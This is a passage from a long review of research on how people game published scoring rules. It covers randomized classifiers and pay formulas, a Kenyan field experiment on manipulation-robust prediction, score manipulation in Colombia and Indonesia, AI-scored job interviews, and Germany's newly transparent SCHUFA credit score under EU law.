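Suppose a place is worth 10 and each of the two rules has an even chance of being used. An applicant who would have to spend 6 to satisfy either rule, and 12 to satisfy both, would game either one if it were the only rule. Under the lottery, satisfying one rule is worth only 5, so the applicant does nothing. If the applicant would instead have to spend 4 on one rule and 8 on the other, they game only the first and get in half the time. Someone who already satisfies one rule won't spend 6 on the other, because it would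 add only 5. The lottery also discourages qualified applicants, so it works best when the people who could game one rule but not both are mostly unqualified.

Geary and Gouk tested lotteries between decision trees on data about card fraud, financial distress among borrowers, and house prices, with simulated gaming. At the levels of gaming difficulty most favourable to the lottery, it was more accurate than the best single tree by 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very hard or so easy that everyone could do it. Using more than two trees helped little more.

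They also compared the lottery with keeping one fixed tree partly or wholly secret while applicants pooled their results. At first, secrecy did at least as well as the lottery, and much better on two of the datasets. But in the fraud data, the secret tree's accuracy fell below the lottery's after applicants had shared about 100 results, even though 5 per cent of those results were wrong. The lottery kept its advantage because applicants can't use past results to predict which tree will be drawn next.

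Cautious applicants had more trouble identifying a secret tree. They changed their features only when both possible trees would accept them, so their results often didn't reveal which tree was in use. On two of the three datasets, they never identified the tree from ordinary applications. When 5 per cent of applicants deliberately tried features on which the trees disagreed, the secret tree lost its advantage on all three. An applicant who runs such a test gains nothing from it, but a company that sells advice to applicants might pay for one.

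### Random weights for employees

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer analyse this idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018) for an employee with two tasks. The employer wants both tasks done but can't tell which one a particular employee finds easier.

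If an employer publishes a formula that rewards two tasks equally, each employee works only on the one they find easier. Letting employees choose between two formulas doesn't solve the problem, because a formula that pays extra for the second task, to encourage people who find it hard, is even more attractive to people who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear formulas can get both types of employee to work on both tasks.

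Their alternative is to pay according to

w = α + βx₁ + kβx₂

with a probability of one half, and otherwise according to the same formula with the tasks swapped. Here w is pay, x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the two tasks, α is fixed pay, β is the reward for the favoured task, and k, which is below 1, sets the relative reward for the other. Employees know both formulas and the odds, but not which formula will apply. If they dislike risk enough, they work on both tasks as a kind of insurance.

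The lower k is, the more evenly employees divide their effort, but the more risk they bear, and the employer must pay them for it. Ederer and colleagues find that a published formula is better if employees have no private information about which task they prefer, if they don't mind risk much, or if the employer can manage with one task done well. The random formula is better when both tasks matter enough and employees only slightly prefer one to the other, or when employees are very averse to risk and the performance measures are accurate. In these cases, the employer can earn nearly as much as if it knew each employee's preference.

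A college doesn't pay its applicants, so it wouldn't have to compensate them for uncertainty about its weights. But that uncertainty might lead some of them not to apply.

### Who applies

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies people who can't change their features and choose only whether to apply. A firm screens applicants with a classifier, then gives those who pass a costly trial that reveals whether they are qualified. The firm publishes only the classifier's precision for each group, meaning the share of those passing the screen who are qualified.

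If the trial costs a fraction c of what the job is worth, members of a group apply when

precision for the group ≥ c.

When c is 0.7, everyone in a group with 75 per cent precision applies, but nobody in a group with 65 per cent precision does, not even its qualified members.

A firm that understands this can use its classifier to control who applies. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the share of qualified people is below c in every group, a classifier free to treat groups differently is most accurate when it attracts only the group it can classify best. In a simulation with census data and four racial groups, an ordinary classifier was 85.2 per cent accurate among applicants, and three groups applied on average. A classifier trained to account for who applies was 91.1 per cent accurate, and about one group applied. They also encouraged the classifier to pass equal shares of every group,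 which limits the firm's power to choose among them. Accuracy fell to 86.5 per cent, and fewer than one group applied on average.

These accuracy figures leave out everyone who did not apply. A firm with a few vacancies might be happy with a small pool that it can judge well, but one with many vacancies could lose more from missing qualified people than it gains from better screening.

The model also assumes that people know nothing about their own ability beyond their group's figure. Candidates who were sure they were qualified would apply regardless of the published precision, and those who were sure they weren't would stay away. The published figures would then matter mainly to people who were unsure whether they were qualified, and the firm would have less influence over who applied.

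## A field experiment in Kenya that varied how much of the rule people saw

Most of the tests described so far used simulated applicants, so their results depend on how researchers assumed applicants would respond. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) instead paid 1,557 people in Kenya by rules that only some of them could see. The three researchers knew of no earlier test with real people of a rule designed to withstand gaming. Earlier versions of the paper were called *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023). An online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), hosted by the American Economic Association, describes the experiment in more detail.

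Many Kenyan lenders judge borrowers by how they use their phones, and in 2018 about 27 per cent of adults owed money on a digital loan. Borrowers therefore have a reason to find out which habits affect the lender's decision. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid each participant according to what that person's phone use suggested about their income or some other characteristic.

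### Weekly challenges

The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited adult smartphone owners, many of whom it found in markets and other public places. The planned sample, according to the AEA RCT Registry, was about 1,200. Participants answered a survey and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, battery level and location.

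Each Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their habits. In others, the app paid them for one behaviour, for instance 12 shillings for each incoming call. (A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.)

In the last eight weeks of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings ($10) to people whose phone use resembled that of a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people whose phone use resembled that of someone intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The researchers randomly varied which of eight characteristics a challenge rewarded, the kind of rule it used and how much of the rule participants saw.

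When the rule was secret, participants saw only the characteristic and the maximum reward. Publishing the rule added the formula in words and sliders that showed what different habits would earn. One formula paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants who had seen a published rule for a characteristic never later got a secret one for it.

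The researchers compared a standard rule, which assumes nobody will react to it, with a robust rule, which allows for gaming. Participants couldn't tell the two apart when the rules were secret, so the researchers could score the same 1,344 person-weeks of behaviour under both. They observed another 2,544 person-weeks under published rules, about half with each kind.

The decision maker's payoff in this experiment is accuracy, in the sense of paying people the right amount. A person of above-median intelligence should get $10, for example, and anyone else nothing. For income, the right payment rises with earnings until it reaches $10 for roughly the top tenth. The prediction error is

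√(average of (right payment − payment under the rule)²).

### Measuring what gaming costs

To build the robust rule, the researchers first measured people's ordinary habits in the weeks with fixed payments. They then used the single-behaviour challenges to estimate how hard each habit is to change. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the cost of a change grows with its square. Changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a person cd²/2, where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. For a reward of w per action, this gives

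change in behaviour = w/c.

The estimate of c is 0.035 for sending texts and 0.480 for making calls. A reward of one cent per action should therefore lead to about 29 more texts a week but only 2 more calls. In the data, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, although people seemed to respond less to penalties.

For a person with gaming ability γ, the change is γw/c. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability finds gaming about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Technical skill explains little of this difference, since people who called their skills advanced found gaming only 9 per cent easier on average.

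With these estimates, the researchers could predict how people would respond to any published weights. They then searched for the weights that would give the smallest average squared error after that response:

average of [y − α − Σ wₖ(xₖ + γwₖ/cₖ)]².

Here y is the right payment, α is a fixed amount, xₖ is how often the person would ordinarily do behaviour k, and wₖ is the weight on it. The calculation applies the earlier idea of committing to a rule with applicants' responses in mind, but uses measured costs of gaming. The standard rule comes from the same calculation without the γwₖ/cₖ term, using LASSO, a form of regression that drops the less useful features. The researchers limited both rules to three behaviours so that participants could read them on a small phone.

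The table shows the two income rules. The last two columns apply the formula w/c to a person with a gaming ability of 1.

| Behaviour | Difficulty of changing it, c | Standard weight, cents | Robust weight, cents | Predicted weekly change, standard rule | Predicted weekly change, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 | −11.3 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
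| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

The standard rule penalises texts because, in the data, people who sent more of them tended to earn less. But sending fewer texts is easy, so the robust rule cuts their weight by nearly three-quarters. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change. Calls are harder still to change, and their weight falls by only 13 per cent.

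Most of the robust rule's advantage comes from allowing for differences in gaming ability. When the researchers left those differences out, their model predicted which published rules would do well about as poorly as a model that assumed nobody reacted. This fits Frankel and Kartik's theory, in which a lender can subtract gaming that is the same for everyone but not gaming that varies between people.

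### Prediction error in secret and in public

When participants saw the rule, about 75 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour across all the challenges were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5 per cent when they didn't. In the income challenge, people who saw the rule made about 14 more calls a week and sent 17 or 18 fewer texts. Those who didn't see it made about 5 fewer calls and sent 12 or 13 more texts, which would have lowered their pay. All four estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance, but they suggest that people who knew only what the app was trying to predict were poor at guessing which habits counted.

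The next table gives the prediction error in dollars, with standard errors in brackets.

| Challenges | Rule | Secret | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Standard | 3.549 (0.249) | 3.675 (0.179) |
| Income | Robust | 3.525 (0.218) | 3.484 (0.200) |
| All | Standard | 3.780 (0.078) | 4.641 (0.167) |
| All | Robust | 3.710 (0.070) | 4.130 (0.127) |

The cost of transparency is the increase in error when a decision maker gives up a secret standard rule. If it publishes that rule, its error rises by

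4.641/3.780 − 1 = 23 per cent,

with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. If it switches to the robust rule and publishes that instead, its error rises by

4.130/3.780 − 1 = 9.3 per cent,

with a standard error of 4.2 points. The robust rule therefore removes $0.51 of the $0.86 increase, or 59 per cent. That share is uncertain, with a standard error of 18.7 points, so the usual 95 per cent range runs from about 22 to 96 per cent. The 2020 version of the paper gave similar figures, 23 and about 8 per cent.

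The increase in error looks larger when measured as squared error, which the rules were designed to minimise and the researchers had originally planned to report. Squaring the figures in the table gives an increase of about 51 per cent for the standard rule and 19 per cent for the robust one.

The robust rule did slightly better than the standard one even in secret, though this could be chance (p = 0.089). Publishing the robust rule would therefore raise the error by 11 per cent for a decision maker that already used it in secret, compared with 9.3 per cent for one that used the standard rule in secret.

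A decision maker could have estimated in advance how much publishing a robust rule would increase its error. Using only data from the earlier weeks, the model predicted an increase of 9.8 per cent, close to the actual 9.3. It greatly overestimated the error of the published standard rule, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. The robust method apparently works by avoiding weights that would lead to a lot of gaming, even when its estimate of the amount of gaming is wrong.

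### How reliable the 23 per cent figure is

The researchers chose characteristics partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, which they acknowledge favours characteristics whose rules are sensitive to gaming. The average increase in error across a wider range of characteristics could therefore be lower than 23 per cent. For income alone, publishing the standard rule raised the error by 3.6 per cent, and the difference between the two published rules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Across all the challenges, that difference is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.021).

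The appendix also includes a check that excludes people who had earlier been paid to change any of the behaviours in the rule they faced. The robust rule still has lower error than the standard one, but transparency no longer increases error. The standard rule's error is $5.12 (standard error 0.45) when secret and $4.68 (0.16) when published, and the robust rule's error falls from $4.41 to $4.11.

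The secret figures in this check look odd, though. It keeps 1,155 of the 1,344 secret person-weeks, and if each counted equally, dropping the other 189 could have raised the standard rule's error from $3.78 to at most about $4.08. The researchers average the error across rules, so a few rules with hardly anyone left may explain the larger increase. The check still makes the cost of transparency less certain than its standard error suggests. There is better evidence that the robust rule outperforms the standard one when both are public.

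The researchers lost a week of data to a server failure and later found mistakes in how they had calculated some of the robust rules. Under their final model, the median robust rule they used still achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement. Some participants dropped out of individual weeks, but they had to accept each challenge before seeing it, so they couldn't turn one down because they disliked its rule.

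### Simpler ways to allow for gaming

A lender might not want to run 19 weeks of paid trials before setting its weights. The researchers used their model to simulate cheaper methods. For income, publishing a newly fitted standard rule would give an error of $3.88, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule. A standard rule that used only the half of behaviours that are hardest to change would give an error of $3.60, but the lender would still have to know which behaviours those were.

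The researchers also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but a rule built from them would have an error of $3.64, achieving about four-fifths of the improvement from the full method.

A lender could also keep refitting its rule to the latest behaviour. In the simulations, refitting performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When the rule predicted intelligence, it ended up less accurate than the original.

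None of these methods could help much with intelligence, because phone habits barely predict it. A rule that ignored phones and paid everyone $5 would have an error of $5.00. The model's estimated error is $4.97 for the standard rule when secret and $4.99 when published, and slightly under $4.98 for the published robust rule. Phone habits also explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income. A decision maker therefore had little useful information to lose by publishing a rule for either characteristic, but could still do worse than a flat payment by continuing to reward habits that people had gamed. Some of the other characteristics, such as the number of texts a person had sent in their first week, were presumably easier to predict.

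### From phone habits to loans

Participants in the income challenge had little to gain from gaming the rule. The average payment under published rules was between $3.50 and $4.00 a week, not far below the typical Kenyan digital loan of $4.80, but most of the payment in the income challenge didn't depend on gaming. By the model's estimates, a person with a gaming ability of 1 could raise their pay under the standard income rule by only about 5 cents a week. The larger changes estimated from the experiment would have earned only about 15 cents. A borrower just below a lender's cut-off would have much more reason to game the rule, because a few more calls could get them a whole loan. Publication could therefore cost a lender more than the experiment suggests, at least if many applicants were close to the cut-off.

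The payments also rose smoothly with the score, so the results are more relevant to a lender setting the size of a credit line than to one accepting or rejecting applicants. Every rule was a simple weighted sum, so the results provide little evidence about complex rules that applicants would struggle to understand. The error measure counts overpayment and underpayment equally, but the two would affect a lender's profit differently.

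Participants also had unusually good help understanding the published rules. Staff taught them how the challenges worked, and the app gave them a short formula and a calculator. Borrowers who had only a legal notice to read would probably misjudge the weights more often, as many people did in Ebrahimi and colleagues' survey, and so game the rule less effectively. Publishing the rule would then do less harm to the decision maker.

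Before the challenges began, the researchers had recorded the characteristics they were trying to predict, so participants had no way to improve them. Making more calls to look rich, for example, didn't make someone richer. The experiment therefore can't detect any gain from publishing causal features.

The paper also allows that gaming can itself be informative, as in Spence's model, depending on who finds it easy. The researchers simulated a case in which the people who deserved higher payments were also better at gaming. Gaming reduced the standard rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, and the robust rule, which used this pattern, had an error of 10.4. When the people who deserved less were better at gaming, the error was 80.1 for the standard rule and 29.5 for the robust rule.

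Finally, participants had little time to work out a secret rule, because each challenge lasted a week and the next one often concerned a different characteristic. The 23 per cent figure therefore compares publication with secrecy when it is most effective, before applicants have had time to learn from one another.

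## What happened where scoring rules became known

In Kenya, the researchers decided who saw the rule, and participants could gain only a few dollars. Governments, employers and credit bureaus have also revealed parts of their rules, sometimes to people with health insurance, jobs or loans at stake. These cases are often harder to interpret, because a decision maker may reveal a rule to everyone at once and may also change the rule when revealing it. Most studies of these cases measure how people's behaviour changed, but not how much the change hurt the decision maker.

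### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor) on their housing, utilities, education and household circumstances. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers.

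Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed these records for about 18 million people in urban areas. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of families did not clearly jump at the cut-off of 47. From 1998, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003. Camacho and Conover found no such gap when they applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect benefits.

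They also looked for copied answers. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997, and 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people who lived in different neighbourhoods and all scored 31.

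In most cases, the recorded score matched the score calculated from the recorded answers, so people who cheated had usually falsified the answers and let the program calculate the score. This is much easier for someone who knows the formula.

Local politicians probably did much of the cheating to win votes. The gap at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before an election. Even before officials had the formula, municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around elections, and many residents at the time thought an interview was enough to qualify. The journal version, *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), calls the earlier behaviour strategic and the later behaviour corrupt.

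Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, about a third of the number who should have qualified. If everyone who should have qualified did qualify, one beneficiary in four had an altered score. They estimate the cost at about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget.

The government's loss could be smaller than this if the formula had wrongly excluded some of these people. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that lowering the scores of people truly in need would have improved welfare. The Colombian records show roughly how many people's scores changed, but not how many of those people were poor enough to deserve help, and the government's payoff depends on both.

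The timing doesn't show how much of the cheating was due to the formula, either, because people were also learning in these years that they needed a score of 47 or less, and there was no group of municipalities without the formula to compare with. Still, a gap that opened exactly at the cut-off, within months of the pamphlet, is hard to explain except by cheating. Camacho and Conover found that neither the 1999 recession nor a shift towards poorer neighbourhoods could have produced it.

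Colombia began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Individuals still manipulated the census, according to a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that Camacho and Conover cite.

### Indonesia's extra questions

Indonesia also scores households on their possessions to decide who gets benefits. Only a few officials in Jakarta know the formula, but households can see what the census asks and may guess that owning certain things counts against them. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether households act on such guesses.

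The 2015 census covered 25 million households. The researchers randomly assigned two of its questions across the country's 34 provinces. The first was either whether the household owned a flat-screen television or how many rooms it had, and the second was about either SIM cards or modern toilets. The government held meetings in every village to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits, but it didn't say which answers mattered.

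About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. Overall, 11 per cent reported owning a flat-screen television. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower where the census had asked about televisions, a drop of about 15 per cent. A year later the difference was only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The other three questions had no detectable effect.

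Televisions sold just as well in the provinces where the census had asked about them as elsewhere. Sales would have had to fall by 61 per cent to cause a real 15 per cent drop in ownership so quickly, and Banerjee and colleagues could rule out a fall of more than about 4 per cent. They conclude that at least 96 per cent of the reported drop came from households hiding or denying their televisions.

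Households may have lied about televisions in particular because a television is easier to hide than a room or a toilet and looks more like a sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that if the formula had included televisions, many owners could have raised their chance of benefits by 12 percentage points by denying that they owned one. Lying about one of the other items would have raised it by 3.5 to 7 points.

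None of this measures the government's payoff. The survey had no influence on benefits, and the final formula used none of the four new questions. If people lied in a survey that couldn't help them, some probably lied to the census too, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect that.

### Why the two countries differ

In both Colombia and Indonesia, the clearest evidence is of false records, although the results seem to conflict because Colombia had mass manipulation and Indonesia had a brief drop in reported televisions. Camacho and Conover didn't find that Colombians had changed how they lived. The Indonesian study found that people didn't change what they bought, but they could still have lied a good deal.

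Colombian officials could falsify records on a far larger scale than any household could. An Indonesian family that wants to look poorer has to hide its television from the interviewer, while an official with access to the municipal data could change the answers of thousands of families and gain votes. With that access, lowering the score of a family that wasn't poor was also no harder than lowering a poor family's score. Publication harms the decision maker most when it is no harder to manipulate the scores of unqualified applicants than those of qualified ones.

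The officials also knew the weights and the cut-off, so they could find one set of answers that qualified and use it repeatedly. Indonesian households knew only which questions the census asked. They couldn't tell whether or how much a television counted, or whether they were close enough to the cut-off for it to matter.

The reward also came sooner in Colombia, where a lower score could bring health insurance straight away. In Indonesia, households had already answered the census by the time of the survey, so going without a television could help them only at the next census, three or four years later. Few people would give up a television for that, especially when they could deny having one.

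People sometimes change how they live when a rule is simple and the reward is certain. Banerjee and colleagues mention the window taxes of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and Scotland, which treated windows as a sign of wealth and led people to board them up. The Indonesian census, by contrast, asked about 34 characteristics and possessions, so losing any one of them would usually have made little difference.

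An agency that publishes its formula may therefore be able to limit the damage by controlling who records the data. Weak evidence for this comes from Colombia, where the gap at 47 was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, who could monitor officials.

### Telling applicants how software will judge an interview

Employers can't easily stop applicants from exaggerating in an interview, because the applicants supply the answers. Many now ask applicants to record video answers, which software then scores. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, reports eight studies on whether explaining the scoring makes applicants more or less honest.

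In the first main experiment, 466 people answered two interview questions on video for a managerial job at an invented company. The researchers told one group that a person would judge the videos and another that an AI system would. They told a third group about the AI system and explained what it would assess. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, this included facial expressions, the sentiment of the answers and certain keywords, which would be used to rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. The researchers described these features only in general terms and gave no weights or pass mark.

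Afterwards, participants rated statements about themselves, such as that they had invented accomplishments, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 2.05 among those who knew only that an AI system would judge them and 1.51 among those given the explanation, about the same as with a human judge. The explanation also reduced stress and led people to talk more about their real skills. Tripling the performance bonus from $4 to $12 made little difference to these results.

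In a more realistic study, Lakhiwal and colleagues paid 398 people $3 for a short piece of writing and invited them to apply for one of 100 places on a second job, which paid $50 for two hours' work. The table shows how the explanation changed the results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deception that applicants admitted, on a 7-point scale | −0.33 (0.15) | +0.05 (0.11) |
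| Rise in stress during the interview, in scale points | −0.71 (0.17) | +0.02 (0.17) |
| Embellishment that outside raters noticed, in scale points | −0.50 (0.20) | −0.01 (0.21) |
| Interview performance as rated by people, in standard deviations | +0.25 (0.13) | −0.10 (0.15) |

The raters had read each applicant's earlier writing, so they could compare the interview with some evidence of real ability. Their ratings make it less likely that the explanation only made people less willing to admit lying. The improvement in interview performance is less certain than the other effects of explaining the AI judge.

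Explaining the human judge's criteria changed little, probably because applicants already have a good idea of what interviewers want. Those who faced an unexplained AI system had to guess its criteria, and Lakhiwal told the university that they seemed to throw "the kitchen sink" at it. Secrecy seems to have led them to exaggerate in every way they thought might help, so it didn't stop them from gaming the rule.

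The explanation also came too late for applicants to prepare much. In the first experiment, they had 90 seconds to prepare each answer. Someone who learned the criteria weeks earlier could rehearse expressions and keywords, or pay a coach to find out which ones scored well. The studies are therefore better evidence about the effect of a brief explanation on the day than about the effect of a scoring guide applicants can study.

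Whether the employer gains from more honest answers depends on whether people or software score them. Human raters tended to mark embellishers down, but the commercial software did not. In the first experiment, the software gave the group without an explanation an average of 61.4 out of 100, compared with 56.8 for the group with one, so an employer that relied on it would have preferred the group that exaggerated more. Human raters who could see the software's scores relied on them too heavily and discounted their own judgement.

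Lakhiwal and colleagues invited 100 applicants to do the second job, designing a flyer, but left the job itself outside the scope of the study, so they can't say whether the explanation helped select better workers. Their literature review includes a 2008 study of ordinary structured interviews by Klehe and colleagues, in which telling candidates the criteria improved their performance without making the interview worse at predicting how they would do.

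### Showing people their own score

A decision maker can also tell people how they scored without revealing the rule. Bauer and Gill (2023) tested this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* with a game that resembles a loan and measured the lender's payoff directly.

An investor can keep 10 units of money or hand them to a borrower, who then receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing. The investor gains only if the borrower returns more than 10. A machine-learning model used borrowers' questionnaire answers to predict which of them would do so, and it was right about 63 per cent of the time on test data.

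The 566 participants all played as borrowers, in five groups. One group decided how much to return without any prediction. Others decided how much to return if the model predicted they would return more than 10, and how much if it predicted they wouldn't. Because each person answered for both predictions, Bauer and Gill could compare how the same people responded to a right prediction and a wrong one.

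| What the borrower knew | Average returned after a favourable prediction | Average returned after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, which the investor had also seen | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| The prediction, which the investor had not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 |

Borrowers who had no prediction returned 12.15 on average. When both the borrower and the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction, borrowers returned about a quarter less, which was less than the investor had put in. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers treat the prediction as a guide to what others expect of them. Borrowers can also tell themselves that an investor who goes ahead despite a bad prediction doesn't mind losing money.

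If these averages applied to every borrower, an investor who funded only people with favourable predictions would gain 1.30 per loan by disclosing the predictions. An investor who funded everybody would gain 1.30 on each loan to those people and lose 3.02 on each of the others, and so would benefit overall only if at least 70 per cent of borrowers had favourable predictions.

Disclosure mainly changed the behaviour of people whom the model had misclassified. Borrowers who generally tended to return favours returned 13.73 when they saw no prediction, but only 9.49 when they saw that the model had wrongly predicted they would be selfish. Because the wrong prediction had come true on average, an investor who later checked the model against these repayments would overestimate its accuracy, even though the disclosure had lost money.

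The borrowers could keep everything without consequences, and 10 units were worth only a dollar. People who owe money to a bank have stronger reasons to repay, whatever their score. The effect seems more plausible for things a decision maker can't enforce, such as how hard a new employee works.

### SCHUFA's published credit score

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, kept its scoring formula secret for decades. In 2018, two campaign groups, Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, started OpenSCHUFA, a volunteer project to work out the formula. A few thousand people sent in their credit reports. Journalists who analysed the reports found that some people had poor scores without any record of missed payments, but they didn't recover the formula.

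Borrowers already had some information about how they were scored. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg notes that the number of bank accounts, credit cards and mobile phone contracts was known to count. But the industry association BIIA explains that SCHUFA gave companies a different score from the basic score it gave consumers. A borrower who learned to raise the basic score might therefore not have raised the score that a lender saw, much as the simulated borrowers often misjudged a hidden lending rule.

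SCHUFA introduced its new score to the public on 17 March 2026. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can see the criteria and calculate the score themselves. The score uses twelve criteria, each worth a number of points, and SCHUFA says they do not include age, sex, origin or name (Biallo, 2026). The old method used 250 criteria (IamExpat, *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*). Consumers and companies now see the same number, which SCHUFA calls the world's first completely transparent credit score.

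How easily borrowers can game a SCHUFA score depends on its criteria. These include past payments, the number, type and age of a person's contracts, and how often the person applies for credit, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. Nobody can quickly acquire a long history with a bank, so publishing that it counts carries little risk. It is easier to apply for credit less often. SCHUFA now counts all enquiries within 28 days as one, according to the law firm PwC Legal, so people can compare several offers without losing points for each.

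There still seems to be no public evidence on whether borrowers have gamed the new score or defaulted more often. It is early for such evidence, because many loans take more than a few months to go bad. SCHUFA also dropped more than 200 criteria when it published the formula, so a rise in defaults might come from that change and not from anything borrowers did.

The gradual changeover could help researchers separate these effects. In its answer to the question *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA said that about 25 per cent of the companies that had used its older industry scores were using the new one. It expected about half of all its customers to be using it by the end of 2026. Researchers could compare defaults at lenders that had switched with defaults at lenders that hadn't, although lenders that switch early may differ from the rest in other ways.

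Many borrowers may not respond to a published scoring rule at all. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey in which most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good to good or worse, although their finances hadn't changed. They didn't understand their result even though the rule was published, so they would presumably struggle to game it too.

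### What EU law requires lenders to explain

SCHUFA published its points after a ruling that widened its legal duties. European data protection law already gave people the right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions about them. In a case against SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score counts as such a decision if a contract depends heavily on it. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg explains that consumers can therefore demand to know how their score is produced.

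In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court said more about what this information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency didn't have to disclose its whole algorithm. If it wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

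The duty therefore covers the features, since people can learn which of their data the agency used and how, but it doesn't generally cover the full set of weights. However, the Court suggested that an agency could meet the duty by telling people how much different data would have changed their result, which reveals something about the weights. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that one fewer credit card would have been enough, the applicant learns how much that card counted at the cut-off.

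When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive will also let that person ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and for a human to review it. The directive is due to apply from 20 November 2026.

These rights concern one person's own case, and people are most likely to use them after a refusal. A lender can meet them without publishing anything to future applicants, as SCHUFA has chosen to do. But if enough rejected applicants shared their explanations, they could work out much more of the rule than OpenSCHUFA's volunteers could from scores alone.
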